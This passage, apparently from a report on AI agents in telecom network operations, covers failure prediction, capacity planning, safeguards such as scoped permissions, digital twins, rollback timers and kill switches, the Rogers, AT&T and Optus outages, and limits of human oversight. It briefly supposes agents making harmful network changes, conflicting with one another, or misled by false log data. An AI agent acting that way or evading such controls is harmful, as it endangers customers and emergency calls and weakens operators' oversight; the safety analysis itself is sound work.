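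T‑Mobile has a similar system, Dynamic CX, which checks public event listings and online activity for likely gatherings (T‑Mobile, June 2026). T‑Mobile (July 2026) reported that the system made over 11,000 automatic adjustments at 12 fan events during that summer's international football tournament, or about 900 per event. The count doesn't measure the benefit, since a badly tuned system that kept reversing its own changes would also make thousands of adjustments.

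Staff had begun preparing months before the first match. T‑Mobile expanded capacity across 57 locations, including stadiums and airports, and its temporary masts carried nearly 290 terabytes of data over 50 event-days. People had planned the network's main capacity and the software tuned the network, which roughly matches the division of work suggested in the table above.

### 239 alarms for 50 failures

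Equipment failures are harder to predict than football matches because they aren't announced in advance. Suppose an operator has 10,000 cells, and 50 of them will fail this week. If its predictor finds 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,950, it raises 40 true alarms and 199 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is right. This happens even though the predictor isn't particularly bad, because healthy cells are so common that a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the real failures do.

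Accuracy is misleading here. The predictor is correct for 97.9 per cent of the cells, but software that never raised an alarm would be correct for 99.5 per cent. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) deals with the same problem in machine-maintenance data, where 96.7 per cent of cases involved no failure. A model that always predicted "no failure" would score well on accuracy but miss all 66 failures in the test set. The researchers therefore also tried setting the alarm threshold to minimise the total cost of missed failures and false alarms.

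The best threshold depends on what the operator does after an alarm. If only one alarm in six is true, acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if preventing a failure is worth more than six times the cost of the action. If the action doesn't always work, preventing a failure must be worth even more.

A remote reset might interrupt a cell for 2 minutes and prevent half of the failures. Resetting all 239 cells would then interrupt service for a total of 478 minutes. If each failure would have lasted 3 hours, the 20 prevented failures would avoid 3,600 minutes of outage. An operator could reasonably automate these resets, preferably running them at night and never while somebody in the cell is on an emergency call.

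If crews visit all 239 flagged cells, the operator pays for 199 wasted visits, about five for every failing cell found, to avoid at most 40 outages. Those crews are also unavailable for faults elsewhere. Even the correct alarms may not save visits, because a failing part needs a technician whether the visit comes before or after it fails.

Screening the alarms first would work better. If a remote test rules out 90 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 90 per cent of the true ones, about 36 true and 20 false alarms remain. Nearly two visits in three would then find a failing cell, and a dispatcher could reasonably approve the visits. This assumes the remote test doesn't make the same mistakes as the predictor.

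A more powerful model won't necessarily solve the problem. *Adaptive Two-Stage Online Learning for Service-Affecting Failure Detection in Mobile Core Networks* (2026) covers failures that have already begun, which should be easier to spot than future ones. Adding a neural network raised the share of failures found but sharply raised the rate of false alarms, because faulty measurements can look like real failures. A simpler model that separated the normal traffic pattern from departures from it best balanced missed failures against false alarms.

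Operators' own figures tend to count technician visits rather than alarms. *AI Predictive Maintenance in Telecom 2026* (Shabeer, 2026) reports AT&T's claim that its AI avoided 3.1 million unnecessary visits in a year. The system also investigates existing faults and determines whether they need a physical repair, so the figure doesn't measure how well it predicts faults. The figure also depends on an estimate of how many visits AT&T would otherwise have made. Shabeer assumes a cost of $50 to $200 per visit and calculates savings of $155 million to $620 million before the cost of the AI, but AT&T hasn't disclosed a savings figure.

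Computer Weekly's *Virgin Media O2 accelerates automation across mobile network* reports that AI monitoring of Virgin Media O2's fixed broadband network cut the need for engineer visits by 12 per cent. The operator is now extending the approach to its mobile network, with engineers keeping full oversight. This oversight is justified because a predictor that works on broadband lines has no track record on base stations.

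Shadow mode suits prediction better than it suits repair. Nobody acts on the warnings, so the operator only has to wait a week and count how many of the flagged cells fail. Judging the predictor becomes harder once an agent acts on the warnings. The operator would see 239 alarms and no failures among the flagged cells whether the agent's resets had prevented every predicted failure or all the alarms had been false.

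To tell the difference, the operator can leave a random tenth of the flagged cells untreated, about 24 a week. About 4 of those should fail if the predictor is still as good as it was in shadow mode. After ten weeks, the operator would have about 240 untreated cells, with about 40 failures, to compare with the treated ones. The operator should exempt any cell whose failure would leave an area without coverage, even though this means learning less about such cells.

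### Ordering equipment before the cell is full

An operator has to order new equipment before it knows how fast demand will grow. Planners usually start from the load in the busiest hour, forecast its growth and set the load at which they want more capacity in place. They set this threshold well below 100 per cent because delays rise steeply as a link fills. In the simplest queueing model, the average delay is proportional to 1/(1 − load). It nearly doubles as the load rises from 62 to 80 per cent, and doubles again by 90 per cent.

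Suppose a cell's busy-hour load is 62 per cent, the threshold is 80 per cent, and new equipment takes six months to arrive and install. The latest safe date for the order depends on growth:

| Growth per month | Reaches 80% | Latest time to order | Load in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | In 18 months | In 12 months | 65% |
| 2 points | In 9 months | In 3 months | 68% |
| 3 points | In 6 months | Now | 71% |

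If planners expect load to grow by 2 percentage points a month, they can wait three months to order. But if it grows by 3 points a month, equipment ordered in month three will arrive in month nine, when the load would be 89 per cent. Whether to order now therefore depends on the forecast's uncertainty, and an agent that reports only the middle estimate leaves out the most important information for that decision.

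The choice also depends on the cost of each mistake. Let's say planners give the middle growth rate a 50 per cent chance and the other two 25 per cent each, and waiting three months would reveal the true rate. If they order now, the equipment sits idle for three months at the middle rate and for 12 at the slow one, an average of 4.5 months. If they wait, they face three months of congestion at the fast rate, an average of 0.75 months. Ordering now is better if a month of congestion costs more than six times as much as a month of idle equipment.

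An agent can easily do this sum, but planners have to decide how much a month of poor service matters. Three months may also be too short to reveal the growth rate, because the three possible loads would differ by only 3 points each, and a school holiday could change the load by as much.

At the fast rate, moving 6 points of load to neighbouring cells would delay reaching the threshold by two months, provided those cells have room. An agent could make this reversible change within approved limits while planners watch how demand develops.

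Agents can also help compare larger options. NVIDIA describes research agents that try alternative plans on digital twins and rank them. For this cell, an agent might compare retuning the antennas, adding a frequency band to the existing mast and building a new site. It should test every option at all three growth rates, since the cheapest plan at 2 points a month may fail at 3. NVIDIA recommends that operators review proposals in higher-risk areas before any change to the live network.

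An agent could reasonably, without asking anyone, update forecasts, flag cells whose order date is approaching and discard options that fail on the digital twin. It might also order standard items, such as software licences, up to a spending limit. The limit should apply to total spending, not to each order, because 200 orders of 5,000 euros come to a million. Planners would keep control of the thresholds, the budget and the decision to build. They may also know things that don't appear in past traffic data, such as that the council has just approved a housing estate or that a landlord wants a mast removed.

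The operator can test the forecasts fairly quickly because it already has years of traffic records. It hides the last 12 months from the agent, asks for a forecast of that period and compares the forecast with the actual traffic, leaving out cells it upgraded during the year. If the agent gives each cell a range that should contain the true load nine times in ten, about 9,000 of 10,000 cells should have loads within their ranges. The results aren't independent, though, because a popular new video service could push most cells above their forecasts at once.

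Purchasing decisions are much harder to test than forecasts, because nobody can observe how an area would have fared with a mast the operator never built. If an agent forecasts well, the operator has reason to stop checking every forecast by hand, but only weak evidence that the agent should choose where to build.

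## What stops a wrong action from reaching the network or spreading?

An agent that can change live equipment will eventually propose a harmful change, even if its record is good. NGMN's August report groups the safeguards by whether they apply before, during or after an action. Operators already have similar safeguards for their engineers' changes, so past outages show where such safeguards tend to fail.

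### Three outages that began with ordinary changes

In July 2022, engineers at the Canadian operator Rogers deleted a filter from some routers, and more than 12 million customers lost service. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecom regulator, explains how the outage happened. AT&T's nationwide outage in February 2024 began with a network change containing an equipment configuration error, according to Benton Institute's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings*. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC* (2024) reports that the outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked over 92 million calls. In September 2025, a firewall upgrade at the Australian operator Optus stopped emergency calls from getting through. No AI agent is known to have caused any of these outages.

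| | Rogers | AT&T | Optus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Deleted router filter | Configuration error in a network change | Firewall upgrade |
| How the harm spread | Routing data flooded the core routers, which crashed within minutes | The network went into a protective mode and disconnected all devices | Emergency calls failed in several states, while most other calls worked |
| Main missing safeguard | Overload limit on the core routers, and a laboratory test | Established practices for testing and reviewing changes | A prompt check that emergency calls still connected |
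| Time to restore service | About 26 hours | At least 12 hours | More than half a day |
| Emergency calls | Many customers couldn't reach 9-1-1 | About 25,000 attempts failed | Hundreds of calls failed |

The Rogers filter had limited which routes the outer routers passed on to the core. Without it, they passed on the full list of internet routes, which used up the core routers' memory and processing power.

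The FCC, the US communications regulator, concluded in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024) that AT&T could probably have prevented or limited its outage by following existing industry advice, such as testing changes in a laboratory, testing again after installation and having a plan to reverse them. All of the advice was almost ten years old or older. Automation could help because software can block any change that has skipped a test, even when staff are in a hurry, although an automatic check with a bad rule will make the same mistake every time.

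### Permission for a single change

Suppose the agent in the motorway example tries to restore the old setting on router 7. It first has to prove its identity, and the operator's systems then check that it is allowed to change this setting on this router. NGMN recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires, just before the access is needed, with a timer that ends it automatically. If the agent writes "router 17" by mistake, the system rejects the command because the permission covers only router 7.

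If performance counters arrive every 15 minutes and the agent's permission expires after 10, the agent loses access before it can see whether the change worked, and it can no longer undo it. The operator could make the permission last longer or have separate software undo the change.

Agents usually reach equipment through shared software, which may have much wider access than any single agent. In *6G* (2026), Soldani, Nahi and colleagues at the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile propose a gateway between agents and network tools. The gateway would check each request against the permissions of the agent that sent it, not its own. Otherwise, an agent without permission to change a router could change it through the gateway.

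The request then goes through a policy check. The policy might forbid router changes during the evening peak, or require a person to approve changes to any router that carries emergency calls. NGMN places one filter before this check to screen the request and another after it to screen the resulting command. The second filter is meant to catch faulty commands, such as one that sets a packet size of 15,000 bytes instead of 1,500.

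These checks probably wouldn't have stopped the Rogers outage. The engineers had approval for the change and deleted the filter deliberately to tidy up the configuration. To catch that kind of mistake, an operator has to predict how the change will affect the rest of the network. False information in a log or ticket can also lead an agent to request a harmful change that breaks no rule.

### Trying the change on a digital twin

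The operator can predict a change's effects by applying it to a digital twin first. The result is useful only if the twin reproduces the network behaviour that matters for that change. To catch the Rogers mistake, a twin would have needed the full list of internet routes, the core routers' memory limits, and the default behaviour of both manufacturers' routers. A twin that modelled only customers' traffic might have predicted no problem.

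A twin that was accurate when the operator built it can also be wrong a month later. Soldani and colleagues suggest how to check this before each use. The twin has to match the network's connections exactly, because if it doesn't show that cell 13 depends on router 7, it can't predict what a change there will do to that cell's customers. For measurements such as delay, they divide the twin's error by the network's normal margin:

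error score = |twin's value − real value| ÷ (limit − normal value)

Suppose the delay is normally 9 milliseconds and must stay below 15, which leaves a margin of 6. If the twin shows 9 milliseconds but the real delay is 12, the score is 3/6, or 0.5. With a limit of 11 milliseconds, the same error would score 1.5, and the twin would show a healthy network when the real one was already missing its target.

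The operator doesn't use the twin if its worst score across all the relevant measurements is too high. Soldani and colleagues leave operators to set the threshold for each type of data, and note that the ITU's standard for network twins doesn't give one either. They also limit the age of the twin's data, because the network may have changed since the last comparison.

### How much checking does each change need?

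Running every change through a full twin would take too long. As an illustration, Soldani and colleagues assume about a million configuration decisions a day in a dense national network. If each trial took one minute, the operator would need almost 700 twins running around the clock. They propose different checks for different risks:

| Action | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact change | Trial on an up-to-date digital twin | Changing which routes reach the core |
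| Routine change | Quick prediction by a simpler model, with doubtful cases sent to the twin | Starting another copy of a core program |
| Real-time adjustment | Limits that the operator has tested in advance | Choosing how to encode a radio signal |

The difficulty is deciding which changes are routine. Soldani and colleagues start from a change's "blast radius", meaning everything in the network that depends on the item being changed. They would send a change to the twin if its blast radius extends beyond one administrative domain, if software can't reverse it automatically, or if the quick model has no experience of similar changes. They would also do so if any affected measurement is so close to its limit that the quick model's predictions aren't precise enough to show whether the change would breach it.

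By these rules, the Rogers change would have needed a full trial, because Rogers hadn't set up automatic rollback on the routers. The deletion was part of the sixth of seven phases in an upgrade. Rogers had first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its risk algorithm gave weight to earlier successes, and the rating had fallen to "low" by then. Staff therefore didn't have to test the change in a laboratory or get higher approval.

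Xona Partners considers this contrary to industry norms. An operator could make the same mistake with an agent's trust score by treating a dangerous change as routine because the agent has a good score. NGMN wants the checks before an action to consider the agent's current trust status, which is sensible as long as they don't allow this.

For a routine change, the quick model predicts a range for each affected measurement, and the operator allows the change only if the whole range is acceptable. If the limit is 15 milliseconds, a predicted delay of 11 to 14 milliseconds would pass, but one of 10 to 16 would not. Soldani and colleagues want the ranges to contain the actual result 99 per cent of the time. In 10,000 changes, about 100 results should fall outside their ranges, and more than 200 would be a warning that the model has become unreliable.

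One miss in 100 is frequent compared with a limit of one harmful action in 1,000, though many misses would be harmless, such as a delay of 14.2 milliseconds instead of 14. The model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations is more worrying. Soldani and colleagues propose that the model score how unusual each situation is, but they concede that there is no general guarantee it will recognise a truly new one. They also don't yet trust quick predictions for antenna tilt and some handover settings, because nobody has measured how far ahead the predictions stay reliable.

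If any of these checks is out of service, the operator should refuse the change by default. Soldani and colleagues make an exception for a few protective actions that the operator has tested in advance, such as withdrawing an agent's access. Without this exception, an attacker could stop the operator from containing an agent by disabling the checks. Their scheme is still a proposal, and they haven't tested it against attacks.

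### Catching the harm in time

Once a change is live, monitoring software compares the network's behaviour with preset limits. In the motorway case, it might trigger a rollback if more than 2 per cent of calls drop. The rollback may come too late if the harm spreads quickly. Rogers' core began to fail within two minutes, so software that read counters every 15 minutes might not have had a new reading before the network went down.

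Protection against such fast failures has to be built into the equipment. An overload limit would have capped how much routing data the core routers accepted, and Xona Partners concludes that it could have prevented the failure. The limit would have worked whether a person or an agent made the change, even if nobody had noticed the mistake. According to Digital Trends, AT&T added technical controls within two days of its outage and scanned its network for equipment that lacked them. AT&T added them so quickly that cost was probably not the main reason they had been missing.

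Dividing the network also limits the damage. Rogers' mobile and fixed services shared one core, so both failed together. Many large operators do the same to save money, and Xona Partners doesn't consider it a design flaw. Rogers has since decided to give each service its own core, which will cost more and leave its staff with more equipment to manage. For agents, a cheaper option is to limit how many routers they may change before a person or an automated system checks the results.

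Monitoring can miss serious harm if it covers only ordinary measurements. When emergency calls failed at Optus, most other calls still worked, and the company learned about the failures from customers. Emergency calls are too rare for their loss to show up in an overall drop rate. If an area averages 10 an hour, there is an 8 per cent chance (e^−2.5) of none in 15 minutes even when nothing is wrong, so a 15-minute gap is weak evidence of a fault. An hour with none would be very suspicious, but by then about 10 calls would have failed. Test calls after every relevant change would reveal the problem much sooner.

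Equipment that keeps working can also make an outage worse. Rogers' base stations kept transmitting after the core failed, so customers' phones found a signal and generally didn't switch to another operator's network to call 9-1-1. Some calls got through over older parts of the network or from newer phones that look for another network automatically. Xona Partners recommends that Rogers test emergency roaming, which lets phones use other operators' networks for emergency calls, in this situation.

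Both operators were slow to warn others. Rogers took almost four hours to notify the companies that carry 9-1-1 calls. AT&T took three hours to tell customers of FirstNet, its service for police, fire and ambulance crews, and by then FirstNet had been working again for nearly an hour. Drafting and sending such warnings would be a fairly safe job for an agent, provided it had a connection that didn't depend on the failed network.

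### When undoing the change is not enough

To reverse a change, staff must know which one to reverse and be able to reach the equipment. Rogers had trouble with both. It had made several changes in the same maintenance window, and its technicians first focused on the core routers, although the faulty setting was on the outer ones. The management network, which engineers use to reach equipment remotely, depended on the core that had crashed. Staff had to travel to sites, and many couldn't phone each other until Rogers sent out SIM cards from other operators. Finding the cause took about 14 hours.

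An agent could cut its own connection in the same way. If its change to router 7 breaks the path between them, the command to undo the change will never arrive. One remedy is a timer on the router that restores the old setting after, say, 10 minutes unless the agent confirms the new one. The agent must wait for evidence that customers' calls work before it confirms, because a reply from the router shows only that the router is reachable.

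Rogers hadn't configured such a timer on any of the routers involved. Xona Partners says it's unclear whether one would have helped on the outer routers. A 10-minute timer would have run out only after the core had crashed. A separate management network is a more general remedy, and Rogers has since built one, with backup connections from other companies. An agent whose language model runs in a distant data centre needs a similarly independent connection, since a fault in the operator's network could cut it off from the equipment it is supposed to repair.

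The effects of a change can also continue after it is reversed. Broadband Breakfast's *February AT&T Outage Blocked 92 Million Calls FCC Says* reports that AT&T reversed the original change and restored FirstNet first. Urgent Communications' *FCC report outlines cause of AT&T's February outage, impact on FirstNet* reports that FirstNet was down for less than three hours, but that AT&T needed 12 hours to restore service to all its commercial customers. This suggests that reversing the change was only a small part of the recovery.

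Recovery can take a long time partly because every phone tries to register with the network again. If 10 million phones do so and the core can register 2,000 a second, the last one waits about 83 minutes, even if every attempt succeeds. Too many attempts at once can overload the core again. Rogers prevented this by limiting how fast phones could reconnect, which it had learned to do after an outage in 2021. According to TelecomLead's *FCC Releases Report on February 2024 Nationwide AT&T Wireless Service Outage*, the FCC also wants operators to have enough capacity to recover promptly.

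Automatic rollback is easier for small actions, and at least one operator already uses it. Rakuten Mobile's energy-saving software switches off 5G cells, or some of the transmitters on 4G cells, and reverses the change if performance gets worse. If this keeps happening, the software opens a ticket for staff. TM Forum validated the system at L4, but its assessment covered the method and supporting evidence, not how well the network performed. The software can take only a few actions, and each has an obvious opposite, which many changes to the core lack.

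### Switching an agent off in the right order

A kill switch stops an agent that is out of control. A person can activate it, or software can do so when the agent or the network crosses a set limit. NGMN says the switch should start an orderly sequence that protects the live network and saves the logs and other operational data, and that it must not shut the system down instantly.

Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. Suppose an agent moving traffic from router 7 to router 8 has removed the old route but not yet activated the new one. If it stops there, the cells behind router 7 lose service, although either route would have kept them in service. With an energy-saving agent, the harm might appear later. If someone stops it at four in the morning, the cells it has switched off will still be off when the morning traffic arrives, unless other software is ready to switch them on.

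A sensible shutdown would first block new actions by the agent. If the agent is wrongly restarting a cell every 10 seconds, a five-minute shutdown without this block would allow 30 more restarts. Separate software would then complete or reverse any unfinished action, switch on any sleeping cells and save the logs. Older automation could take over the agent's ongoing work.

The agent shouldn't manage its own shutdown, because its reasoning may be the problem. The operator can withdraw the agent's access immediately, as long as the recovery software has its own permission, the old settings and a list of the steps the agent took. As Soldani and colleagues point out, disabling an agent doesn't restore the network. The recovery software also has to check which commands took effect before it repeats any. For example, if an order to tilt an antenna down by 1 more degree took effect but the reply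 was lost, repeating the order would tilt the antenna by 2 degrees in total.

AT&T's outage shows that an abrupt protective measure can do a lot of harm, since the network's own protective mode disconnected the customers.

### Agents that undo each other's work

Several agents can conflict even if each one does what its operator intended. Suppose two cells of equal capacity cover the same area, one at 15 per cent load and the other at 50 per cent. An energy agent switches off any cell below 20 per cent, so it switches off the first. Its traffic moves to the second cell and raises the load there to 65 per cent. A performance agent has to keep loads below 60 per cent, so it switches the first cell back on. If each agent acts once every half hour, the first cell could go off and on twice an hour all night.

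Each action could pass every check, because the agents follow their rules and the network can run for a while in either state. Locking the cell so that only one agent can control it at a time wouldn't help, since the agents take turns. Locks are more useful against simultaneous actions, such as two agents restarting neighbouring cells, but they can make an urgent repair wait for a minor task to finish.

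The operator could always give performance priority over energy, but then the energy agent might never save any energy. A shared rule would work better here, such as allowing a cell to switch off only if its neighbour would stay below 55 per cent. In this example, the neighbour would reach 65 per cent, so the cell would stay on. Monitoring software could also look for settings that keep changing back and forth, and alert an engineer.

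NGMN would let agents settle minor conflicts directly with each other. A supervising agent would handle conflicts that cross domains or carry a high risk, and could pass them to engineers. But NGMN found no standard for how agents should share what they know about the current situation, so two agents with the same goal may still work against each other, for example if only one knows that a router is down for maintenance.

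### Finding out what the agent did

After an action, an auditor has to establish what the agent did and why. Soldani and colleagues want a record of the original instruction, the information the agent retrieved, its tool calls and the results of the checks made before it acted. Without the retrieved information, the auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had reasoned badly or had relied on an outdated manual. The operator also needs copies of the logs outside the equipment they describe. At Rogers, staff couldn't initially read the error logs of the routers that had failed.

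Many changes make the audit harder. If agents make 40 changes an hour and a fault appears half an hour after its cause, investigators have about 20 recent changes to check. Rogers' incident team had narrowed the cause to two groups of changes and still took many hours to find it, partly because the team had no logs. Xona Partners advises operators to limit how many changes they make in one maintenance window. But one attraction of agents is that they can make many changes quickly, so a reasonable compromise is to space out changes that affect the same part of the network.

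NGMN wants the operator to update an agent's trust status and reputation after each audit. The audit should count the actions that the checks blocked. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's commands names the wrong router, and the output check catches 95 per cent of those. Only 1 in 20,000 commands then goes to the wrong router, so if the audit leaves out the blocked commands, the agent looks 20 times more reliable than it is. If the operator removed the check because of that result, 20 times as many wrong commands would reach the network.

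## Can people still supervise a system that acts by itself?

Several of the safeguards against wrong actions depend on an engineer who approves a change, notices an alert or stops an agent. She can do this only if she understands what the agent is doing and has enough time to act. As the agent gains authority, she tends to understand less of what it is doing and to have less time to act.

### What the engineer must know, and how fast

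An engineer who investigates a fault herself learns the state of the network as she goes. By the time she finds the router behind the motorway fault, she also knows which cells depend on it and what her colleagues changed overnight. When an agent investigates, the engineer has to get that knowledge some other way.

| Stage | Her job | What she must know | How long she has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing | Find the fault and repair it | The network and its tools | Minutes to hours, while the fault lasts |
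| Checking advice | Judge whether the diagnosis is right | The same, and what evidence would prove the agent wrong | Minutes to hours, while the fault lasts |
| Approving actions | Decide whether a change may go ahead now | What depends on the equipment, and how to undo the change | A few minutes, while other proposals wait |
| Watching for exceptions | Notice that an agent is going wrong, and take over | What the agent has done so far, and what normal behaviour looks like | Seconds to minutes |
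| Setting policy | Decide what agents may do, and within which limits | How the network fails, and each agent's record | Days or weeks |

At TM Forum's L4, where the system makes the decisions, an operator relies mostly on the last two jobs.

Of the ways to supervise an agent, watching it live gives people the least time to react. In an outage that spreads as fast as the one at Rogers, an engineer watching the screens would hardly have time to read the first alarms. She would have a better chance of stopping slower harm, such as when an agent tilts antennas slightly too far every night for a week.

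Setting policy gives people more time, but their mistakes spread further. If an engineer approves a needless restart, one cell goes down for a few minutes, but if she sets a limit too loosely, every agent working under it can make the same mistake.

Each type of action moves through the stages separately, so one engineer may have to do several of these jobs in the same night. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes how air traffic control divides oversight between two roles. Front-line controllers oversee the AI tools for their own sector in real time, while supervisors monitor the tools and the controllers' workload across several sectors. Both can override a recommendation immediately. A NOC could similarly have an engineer for each domain watch its agents and a shift leader watch the engineers' queues.

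### 400 approvals a day

Suppose agents propose 400 actions a day and an engineer needs four minutes to review each one. The reviews take about 27 engineer-hours a day, or more than three eight-hour shifts without a break. If 2 per cent of the proposals are wrong and reviewers catch three in four of those, they stop six wrong actions a day and let two through.

The proposals won't arrive evenly. If a storm produces 100 of them in an hour, reviewing them would take seven engineers the whole hour, or one engineer almost seven hours. She could spend only one minute on each, but then she could barely read the change, let alone check what depends on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face a stream of requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

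Many of these reviews aren't worth their cost. At 60 euros an hour, a four-minute review costs 4 euros. It has a 1.5 per cent chance of stopping a wrong action (2 per cent times three quarters), so it pays for itself only if a wrong action costs more than about 267 euros on average. Mistakenly restarting a quiet cell at night may cost less than that, but a bad routing change in the core could cost millions.

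This is the argument for approval by risk class. Suppose the operator sorts the same 400 proposals like this, and a 20-minute review catches 90 per cent of errors:

| Risk | Proposals a day | Review | Engineer-hours | Wrong proposals | Wrong actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 320 | None beforehand; an engineer checks 16 afterwards, 4 minutes each | 1.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Medium | 60 | 4 minutes each | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
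| High | 20 | 20 minutes each | 6.7 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The work falls from 27 hours to about 12. Almost seven wrong actions a day get through instead of two, although automatic checks should stop some of them. But a wrong high-risk action now gets through about once in 25 days instead of once in 10. An operator should accept this trade only if the low-risk actions really are harmless and easy to undo. Rogers' system rated its disastrous upgrade as low risk, so some actions should need approval whatever their score. Chergui and colleagues suggest restarts of core network functions as one example.

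### Do reviewers catch three errors in four?

That assumption may be too optimistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People with this bias act on wrong advice and overlook problems that the system fails to flag.

Some of the clearest figures come from a radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced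 ones. If engineers rejected wrong proposals at those rates, four to six of the eight would pass each day. But the product was simulated, so the figures may not apply to a working tool, let alone to a NOC.

Advice can still help on average. In the radiography experiment in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct AI feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. By these figures, average accuracy would have improved even if only a third of the feedback had been correct. The average is a poor guide for high-risk approvals, because one bad change in the core network can outweigh the benefit of hundreds of better diagnoses.

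Automation bias may also be weaker among people doing their real jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did their usual kind of work. But wrong suggestions still badly misled the radiologists, who were also experts.

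Of the workplaces studied, a security operations centre, where analysts watch for attacks, is probably the closest to a NOC. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports tests of a Microsoft agent that helps analysts sort suspicious emails. Compared with a control group, analysts with the agent gave verdicts that were 77 per cent more accurate and spent 53 per cent more time on malicious emails. They also didn't simply rubber-stamp the agent's decisions to label emails malicious. These results are encouraging, but Microsoft sells the agent and ran the trial. The rubber-stamping result also covers only emails the agent had flagged, and an analyst who trusts a wrong "harmless" verdict may never look at the email.

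Interface design also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra effort. An approval screen would probably have the same effect if reviewers could accept a change with one click but had to write a reason for rejecting it. It's less clear whether the rush of an outage makes supervision worse, because *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, reports mixed findings on time pressure.

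None of these experiments tested network engineers supervising agents. In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), 105 network engineers used a language-model chatbot while building and running a large demonstration network. Of the ratings they gave its answers, 68.1 per cent were positive, and engineers who understood the tool's capabilities used it more effectively. But ratings of usefulness don't show how many wrong answers the engineers noticed. Bilal and colleagues keep findings from other fields separate from direct evidence to avoid mistaking them for results from agents that can change a network, and the same caution applies here.

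### Taking over after months of watching

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operators are to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, arguing that people lose the skills they need to supervise because the agent now does the work that kept those skills sharp.

Suppose 20 engineers share 2,000 router faults a year, or 100 each. If an agent clears 95 per cent of them, each engineer handles five a year, about one every ten weeks. Those five will also tend to be the hardest, and new recruits will face them without the experience that longer-serving engineers gained by solving hundreds of faults before the agent arrived.

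Letting the agent train recruits is a common suggestion, but it would be safer to have them write down their own diagnosis before they see the agent's. In both radiology experiments, the least experienced participants were the most easily misled. TechTarget reports advice that junior network engineers should instead follow the AI's suggested steps and learn from its explanations, while senior engineers choose among its suggestions and challenge them.

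Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that these effects are modest and that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The distinction is fair, but an operator can't use it to work out how quickly network engineers lose their skills.

Better agents also make errors harder to spot. If 0.2 per cent of proposals were wrong instead of 2 per cent, an engineer who reviewed 100 a day would see about one wrong proposal in a five-day week, and she might well stop looking. But even if she caught none, only 0.8 wrong actions a day would pass in the earlier example, down from two. For routine work, a better agent can therefore more than make up for a worse reviewer. The loss of skill matters most in a rare, severe failure that the agent can't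 handle.

Taking over from an agent that has failed to fix a fault is slow. The engineer has to find out what is broken, what the agent tried and which changes it left unfinished. If agents made 40 changes in the past hour and she spends 30 seconds checking each, she needs 20 minutes before she can do anything useful. A good handover note would list the unfinished actions first, then the causes the agent had ruled out and the evidence against each.

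Control-room experiments have produced more encouraging results for AI advice. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, put 47 participants in a simulated chemical plant, some with AI recommendations and some without. They report that the recommendations reduced perceived workload and improved awareness of the situation. They also cite a nuclear-plant experiment in which 32 graduate students made 25 per cent fewer errors and reached decisions 25 per cent faster with a support system. People handled the incidents themselves in both experiments, so the results support giving engineers advice but don't show how well someone would take over after months of watching software do the work.

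### Are people the weaker safeguard?

People also cause outages, as Rogers' engineers did. Software can reverse a bad change in seconds at any hour, and it isn't prone to the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people.

Human approval also delays good actions. In the earlier example, 392 of the 400 proposals are right. If each one waits ten minutes for a reviewer, customers and equipment wait a total of 65 hours a day so that reviewers can stop six wrong actions. The delay may be worthwhile if one of the six would have cut off a city, but not if all six were needless restarts.

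Nokia's Oguz Sunay draws a similar conclusion in Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*. He wants human judgement "at the governance and approval layer, rather than at every routine decision". Akhil Gokul of Ericsson likewise wants operators to keep control through policies, permissions and authority over changes to the network. Both companies sell network automation and would benefit if operators approved fewer actions by hand.

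The arithmetic mostly supports Sunay on routine decisions, since reviewing 320 low-risk actions takes many hours and prevents little harm. The weak point is that people at the governance layer can't judge whether a limit is safe without knowing how a network fails, and engineers learn that largely by dealing with ordinary faults. An operator that takes people out of routine work has to give them another way to learn it.

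### Controls that don't exist yet

Even a skilled engineer needs a way to intervene. NGMN finds that current frameworks give too little guidance on how engineers should receive escalations from agents, check their decisions, override them, or tune the agents while they are running. Many of the screens engineers would need to state intents, approve decisions and step in "do not exist today". TM Forum has begun to specify new roles and processes, but NGMN warns that without clear guidance, operators may improvise and end up with inconsistent safety practices.

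If an operator uses agents from two suppliers, "override" might reverse the agent's last change in one system, but only pause the agent and leave the change in place in the other. An engineer who confuses the two could leave a faulty router setting active while believing she had removed it.

Engineers also need to be able to tune the agent. If an engineer rejects a restart because the cell serves a hospital, the agent may propose the same restart the next day unless she can add a rule against it. She also needs to see which other actions the rule would block, because a hurried exception for one hospital could stop the agent from repairing any cell in the district.

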